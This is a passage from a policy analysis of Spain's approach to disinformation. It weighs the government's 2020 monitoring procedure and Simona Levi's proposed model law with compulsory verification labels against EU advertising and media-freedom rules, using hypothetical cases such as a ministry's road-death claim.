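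The National Security Council did not approve a procedure for writing the strategy until 28 January 2025. Under *Orden PJC/248/2025, de 13 de marzo* (2025), the Permanent Commission directs a technical group that writes the drafts. Independent experts contribute, the regions can propose changes, and the Council gives final approval. ARTICLE 19 had asked for a different body to approve the strategy and for an advisory committee that included journalists and civil society to oversee it. The order provides for neither, nor for a vote in parliament. The Commission was still working on the strategy when the Council approved the department's annual report on 21 April 2026.

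The expert forum, which grew out of five working groups that met between late 2020 and late 2021, has published much more, and its papers are available from the Department of National Security. *Monetización y economía de la desinformación* (Arroyo Guardeño, de Pedro and colleagues, 2025) covers the business model behind digital disinformation, a subject close to Levi's own. *Estrategias para el seguimiento de actores* (2026), part of the forum's work for 2025 and posted in May 2026, covers technical methods for tracking the people and groups behind campaigns. In September 2025, the forum also held a public conference on disinformation in Spanish.

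The forum's members include a judge of the National Court, two prosecutors who specialise in computer crime, a senior official of the data protection agency and two representatives of the police intelligence service (Departamento de Seguridad Nacional, 2026). This partly follows Cotino Hueso's earlier recommendation to bring in judges and independent authorities. But the forum's experts take part in a personal capacity and write recommendations. They don't supervise the Permanent Commission's decisions.

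The latest annual report still lacks the data that Reporters Without Borders requested in 2020. Its chapter on disinformation describes trends and gives examples, but omits how many alerts officials handled, which cases reached each level and how often officials decided that a suspicious story was true. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the Permanent Commission has been cautious, overzealous or mostly inactive.

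### What if the government is wrong?

Suppose the letter about Zaragoza's tap water is a forgery, but the water really is contaminated. A local reporter publishes genuine test results, and the health ministry, relying on older samples, denies her story. Officials could treat her article as part of the disinformation campaign and track how it spreads. The State Secretariat for Communication could then tell the country that the water is safe. The Procedure gives the reporter no hearing beforehand and no independent body to appeal to afterwards.

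Her article would stay online, though, and no official could use the Procedure to fine her or stop her from publishing new results. The text therefore does not support the charge of direct censorship, but it does support the worry about executive control, vague scope and monitoring, since officials could damage her credibility without having to prove their case to anyone outside the government.

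## What would Levi's own law require, and could it work?

Levi's model law would require anyone who pays for mass information, or issues it from an institution, to check the facts and show readers how they checked them. Under this law, the health ministry that wrongly denied the Zaragoza reporter's story would have had to say how old its water samples were.

### Who would have to check?

Levi and Carles summarise the draft in Revista IDEES and offer it to legislators as a ready-made text. It covers public institutions, political parties and private companies with a massive impact on the population. It also covers the media, communication companies, celebrities, opinion-makers and anyone else who pays or is paid to make information more visible.

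In their 2019 report, Levi and colleagues said large companies would count if their activities affected more than 10% of the population. A national electricity supplier would clearly qualify, but lawyers could dispute what "affect" means for a supermarket chain. The 2019 version made checking compulsory when someone had paid or received money to spread the information. The 2020 summary also includes anything institutions publish, so a minister's press release would need checking even if nobody paid to promote it.

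The law exempts people who speak for themselves without payment, and it doesn't regulate opinions. Levi and Carles go further, saying that information offered for payment or by an institution is "no longer a form of freedom of expression". This is hard to accept as a statement of law, since a newspaper that sells copies and advertising still has the constitutional right to report. Their draft doesn't depend on this claim, because a state can impose some duties on the press without denying it free expression.

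To support stricter duties for the media, they cite Stoll v. Switzerland, in which the European Court of Human Rights stressed the importance of journalistic ethics. The same judgment upheld a fine on a journalist who had published extracts from a confidential diplomatic paper, which makes it an awkward precedent for an organisation that defends whistleblowers.

### What does "truthfulness" mean?

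Article 20 of the Spanish Constitution protects the right to communicate and receive truthful information. Information counts as truthful if the person reporting it took reasonable care to check it beforehand against objective data, even if it turns out to be wrong. Levi and Carles cite Constitutional Court rulings that a vague reference to unnamed sources does not meet this duty.

Judges usually apply this test when someone sues over damage to their reputation. A newspaper that checked its story properly can keep its constitutional protection even if the story contained a mistake. The model law would turn this defence into a general duty and penalise those who fail to check, even if no one sues. This is a much bigger change than Levi and Carles suggest when they say current legislation already includes truthfulness.

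Levi's model law would take its standards for checking information from journalism's codes of ethics, which Xnet's *Electoral Integrity and Political Microtargeting* (2024) describes as guidelines with no binding force. The law would make these standards compulsory and extend them to parties, governments and companies.

The model law would not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. Levi and her colleagues think most content that undermines people's right to truthful information is not deliberately false, and that systematic carelessness does just as much harm. The European Commission's definition of disinformation excludes honest mistakes.

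### The verification label

Publishers would have to check their information and also let readers check it, by attaching a verification label, a table of basic facts about how they prepared the information. Levi and Carles want the label to show whether the story has a source, whether the company it describes paid for it, and whether anyone checked the source or the publisher just copied it.

The 2019 report, from which the model law grew, contains a longer list of things to publish:

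- the details of every source and figure, compared with at least one alternative source;
- the type of source, such as something the journalist saw, an inference, or material that someone prepared for publication, like a poll or a press kit;
- the reasons for leaving out other well-known data, to discourage cherry-picking;
- a check of whether quoted statements match the facts;
- the internal review, by at least one writer, one editor and several reviewers;
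- the publisher's own assessment of how reliable the information is.

Sponsored information on elections, politics or matters of general interest would also show who promoted and amplified it, how much they spent, how they chose the audience and where the advertiser is based. Levi and colleagues would allow exceptions when disclosure put someone at risk.

Anyone who pays or is paid to spread the information would be responsible for the label's accuracy. Levi and Carles want strong penalties, like those for food labelling, but give no amounts in their article. The 2019 report also proposes punishing astroturfing, in which someone hides their connection with the people who created a message or benefit from it.

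The 2024 English edition gives labelling a more prominent place. Levi presents it as one of two main solutions, along with "more democracy", and calls it "preventive" and "compulsory" in a chapter title. In her earlier essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, she explained that preventive checking would complement the later work of fact-checkers, who say what is true or false.

### An example

Suppose the transport ministry spends €60,000 to promote a claim that a new speed limit has cut road deaths by 30%. A newspaper is paid €10,000 of that money to publish the claim as an article. Marta, a nurse in Zaragoza, reads the article and shares it with her friends without being paid.

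The ministry would have to check the figure before publishing it and label it with the source of the crash data. It would need a second source, perhaps hospital records. If a coach crash had made the previous year unusually deadly, the ministry would have to explain why it used that year for comparison. It would also have to disclose the €60,000 and how it chose the audience.

Under the 2019 proposal, a newspaper paid by a ministry to run an article couldn't simply copy the ministry's press release, because big producers of information such as ministries never count as sources that others can repeat without checking. The newspaper's editors would have to check the information themselves and label the article as paid for by the ministry, and they would share responsibility for that label.

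Marta would have no duties, even if the claim were false. But if the ministry paid her €200 to post it to her followers, she would have the same two duties as the newspaper.

Suppose the police find an error in their records, and deaths fell by only 10%. The ministry and the newspaper would face no penalty if they had checked the figure with reasonable care. If the 30% figure was correct but neither had checked it, both could face a penalty.

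### Would the regulator become a judge of truth?

Levi's scheme avoids the most obvious form of this problem, because an inspector could punish a missing source or a hidden payment without deciding whether the story was true. The 2024 book says the issue is the "duty of verification", not truth.

Other parts of the label would require more judgement. Levi and Carles imagine two sources who disagree about whether it is raining, and ask whether the journalist looked out of the window. An inspector could blame a journalist who didn't look, even without knowing what the weather was. But with road deaths, statisticians might disagree about which comparison a careful person would make, and the inspector would have to choose between their methods. The 2019 requirement to check quotations against "real data" calls for even more judgement, because someone must decide what the real data are.

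In *Quién, cómo y qué regular (o no regular) frente a la desinformación*, Cotino Hueso warns against any supposedly objective concept of disinformation. Levi's focus on conduct reduces that problem, but inspectors could still find fault with the methods of newspapers they dislike more often than with those of outlets they favor.

A lot would therefore depend on who enforces the law, and Levi and Carles don't name an authority in their summary. If a ministry enforced it, the government would be inspecting its own claims and its critics', a conflict of interest much like the one in the 2020 Procedure. An independent regulator whose decisions publishers could challenge in court would be safer. A bill published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, would create a Council for the Right to Information, elected by universal suffrage, to protect the right to truthful information.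 Elections would make the council less dependent on ministers, but they would also give parties a strong reason to campaign for control of it.

### Can anyone trace the money?

After the parties refused to itemise their 2016 campaign spending, Levi and colleagues proposed requiring parties to publish such details. Parties, their foundations and other linked organisations would have to disclose the content and cost of each communication service, including work by their own staff, both during and between campaigns. The researchers would put this requirement in Spain's transparency law rather than its party funding law, because changing the funding law takes a larger parliamentary majority.

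This would put an end to such refusals. It would do less about payments that never appear in the accounts.

Xnet later showed how much outsiders can trace when platforms provide data. During the 2024 European election campaign, it used a browser extension to detect political advertisements shown to 89 volunteers in Spain. According to Liberties, a network of civil-liberties groups, Xnet found that campaigns had spent €778,127 on political advertisements between 16 May and 9 June. The method relied mainly on advertisements that political organisations had bought openly on Facebook, so it couldn't detect a party worker paying an influencer in cash.

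Hidden payments are a serious problem for the label. Marta's unpaid post needs no label, so a secretly paid post without one would look the same. The ban on astroturfing would let a court punish the payer if an invoice leaked or an employee talked. Until then, readers might even trust the secret advertisement more, because advertisers who obeyed the law would label theirs with who paid.

### Would readers use the label?

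The survey in which only 5.8% of people said they checked information gives little reason to expect a large audience for a table of sources. Those who thought they could recognise false news mostly said they relied on its content and credibility, or on the outlet or journalist behind it. The figure may miss some people who check occasionally, because respondents were explaining how they judged news.

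Levi answers that the label would give people the tools they lack. But according to the 2019 report, most people also don't verify information, and changing this would take a long time. She offers no trial of the label. Researchers could run one by showing the same false story with and without the label, then comparing how many readers open the sources and how many still believe the story.

The label could be useful even if most people ignored it. A rival newspaper or a retired engineer could use the ministry's crash data to expose a bad comparison, and officials who expected this might be more careful. This is a better argument for the label than hoping that everyone will check facts. The argument is strongest for claims that already attract attention, and weaker for a small advertisement shown to only a few thousand selected voters.

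### What about small outlets and campaign groups?

Levi and Carles expect the law to have a "positive chilling effect", in which anyone who wants to look professional adopts the same standards. A chilling effect usually means that people stay silent because they fear punishment, and small publishers would have some reason to stay silent. The internal review in the 2019 list requires at least four people. A local news site run by two reporters couldn't do that, while a large television company could hire a department to fill in labels.

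The 10% threshold wouldn't protect the two reporters either, since it applies to large companies in general and the law covers media businesses separately. Even if they dropped paid articles, their ordinary reporting would still be part of a business. Legislators could reduce the risk with a shorter label for small outlets and a warning before any fine.

Anonymous sources are another difficulty. Levi's best-known campaign depended on someone who secretly passed on thousands of emails from Miguel Blesa's inbox. If a newspaper had to publish the details of every source, a whistleblower might never contact it. The newspaper could instead state in a label that its editors had checked the emails and were protecting the person who sent them, which would fit the constitutional duty of care. A law would have to state that exception clearly.

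Xnet might sometimes be covered. Barcelona City Council gave it a grant that paid for corrections to the 2019 report, according to the report's opening pages. That grant probably wouldn't trigger the duties because it didn't pay to make the report more visible, but a grant to advertise the report's conclusions probably would. Levi and Carles don't discuss grants, but their test applies equally to campaign groups and companies when money buys attention. There's also a case for including Xnet as an opinion-maker whatever its funding, and it would be odd for Xnet to object when it wants these standards for everyone else.

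### Does existing law already do most of this?

In 2020 Levi and Carles wrote that there was already "ample, even redundant legal groundwork" for their approach, if authorities read European rules more broadly. The EU has since adopted laws on political advertising and the media that cover parts of the scheme, mostly the parts about money.

The EU's political advertising regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Guidance from the BOE says publishers of political advertisements have duties that include labels and transparency notices, and describes a European repository for online advertisements. Readers can find out who paid and how much, which matches several of Levi's fields for sponsored information. But the regulation doesn't require a party to check whether its advertisement is accurate, and it doesn't cover everything a ministry or company says.

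It also led Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to ban political advertisements. Both decided that compliance would cost more than the advertising earned, and their lawyers worried about fines if a forbidden advertisement got through. If two of the largest advertising companies would rather leave the market than disclose who paid, smaller publishers might do the same when faced with Levi's longer list. Meta's ban also makes it harder to repeat Xnet's 2024 study, which depended on advertisements on Facebook.

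The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in most respects since 8 August 2025, deals with media ownership, the protection of sources and state advertising. In *The Business of Disinformation and the Law (1)* (2025), Levi calls the act only partly good news. She welcomes its provisions on ownership and sources but objects to what she calls a "Media Exemption", under which outlets that declare themselves to be media get better treatment from platforms than other reliable sources. She says anyone can claim this status, whatever their journalistic standards.

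This is somewhat overstated. An outlet must declare, among other things, that it is editorially independent and follows regulation or a recognised system of self-regulation, and the largest platforms can reject its declaration. A platform that accepts the declaration must normally explain a planned removal and give the outlet 24 hours to reply, but it can still remove the article. Her underlying complaint is fair, though, because a careless newspaper may get this notice while a careful independent researcher does not.

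The act's rules on state advertising come closest to following the money. Governments must use transparent and objective criteria to choose which media to pay, and must publish who received the money and how much. Spain has drafted a law to apply these rules. In its opinion on the draft, issued on 30 April 2026, the country's markets and competition regulator, the CNMC (2026), said it should get more staff for its new task of monitoring the spending. The central government planned 124 campaigns for 2026 at a cost of €155.6 million, according to the full opinion.

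In the speed-limit example, the draft would make the transport ministry justify its choice of newspaper and reveal the payment. The ministry still wouldn't have to show where it got the 30%.

Spain's 2025 bill on digital services and the media is mainly about platforms. According to the press note *El Gobierno da luz verde al proyecto de ley* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025), it creates channels for reporting illegal content, protects minors and makes advertising on platforms more transparent. The CNMC would supervise digital services and could impose fines of up to 6% of turnover for the most serious breaches. The note mentions no general duty for parties or ministries to check their claims.

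The lower house's leadership sent the bill to the economy committee on 26 August 2025 and let the committee approve it without a vote of the full chamber. A dossier for its members, *Proyecto de Ley por la que se modifican diversas disposiciones legales* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025), followed in October. Levi wanted parties to use the bill to correct the Media Freedom Act's flaws. They could add duties for Spanish institutions, but a national law can't cancel the notice that the Act, an EU regulation, guarantees to media outlets.

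Existing law now requires much of the disclosure Levi wanted, but not general verification or a label showing that this has been done. The EU needed new legislation to require even this much, which weakens her 2020 claim that a broader reading of the old rules would be enough.

No parliament is known to have adopted the model law. According to Barrio's *La regulación de la desinformación en el derecho digital europeo* (2024), every bill on disinformation in Spain had failed by November 2024, the most recent from the left-wing party Podemos. In her September 2025 article, Levi still calls for compulsory verification and traceability, and mentions no legislature that has taken up her model law.
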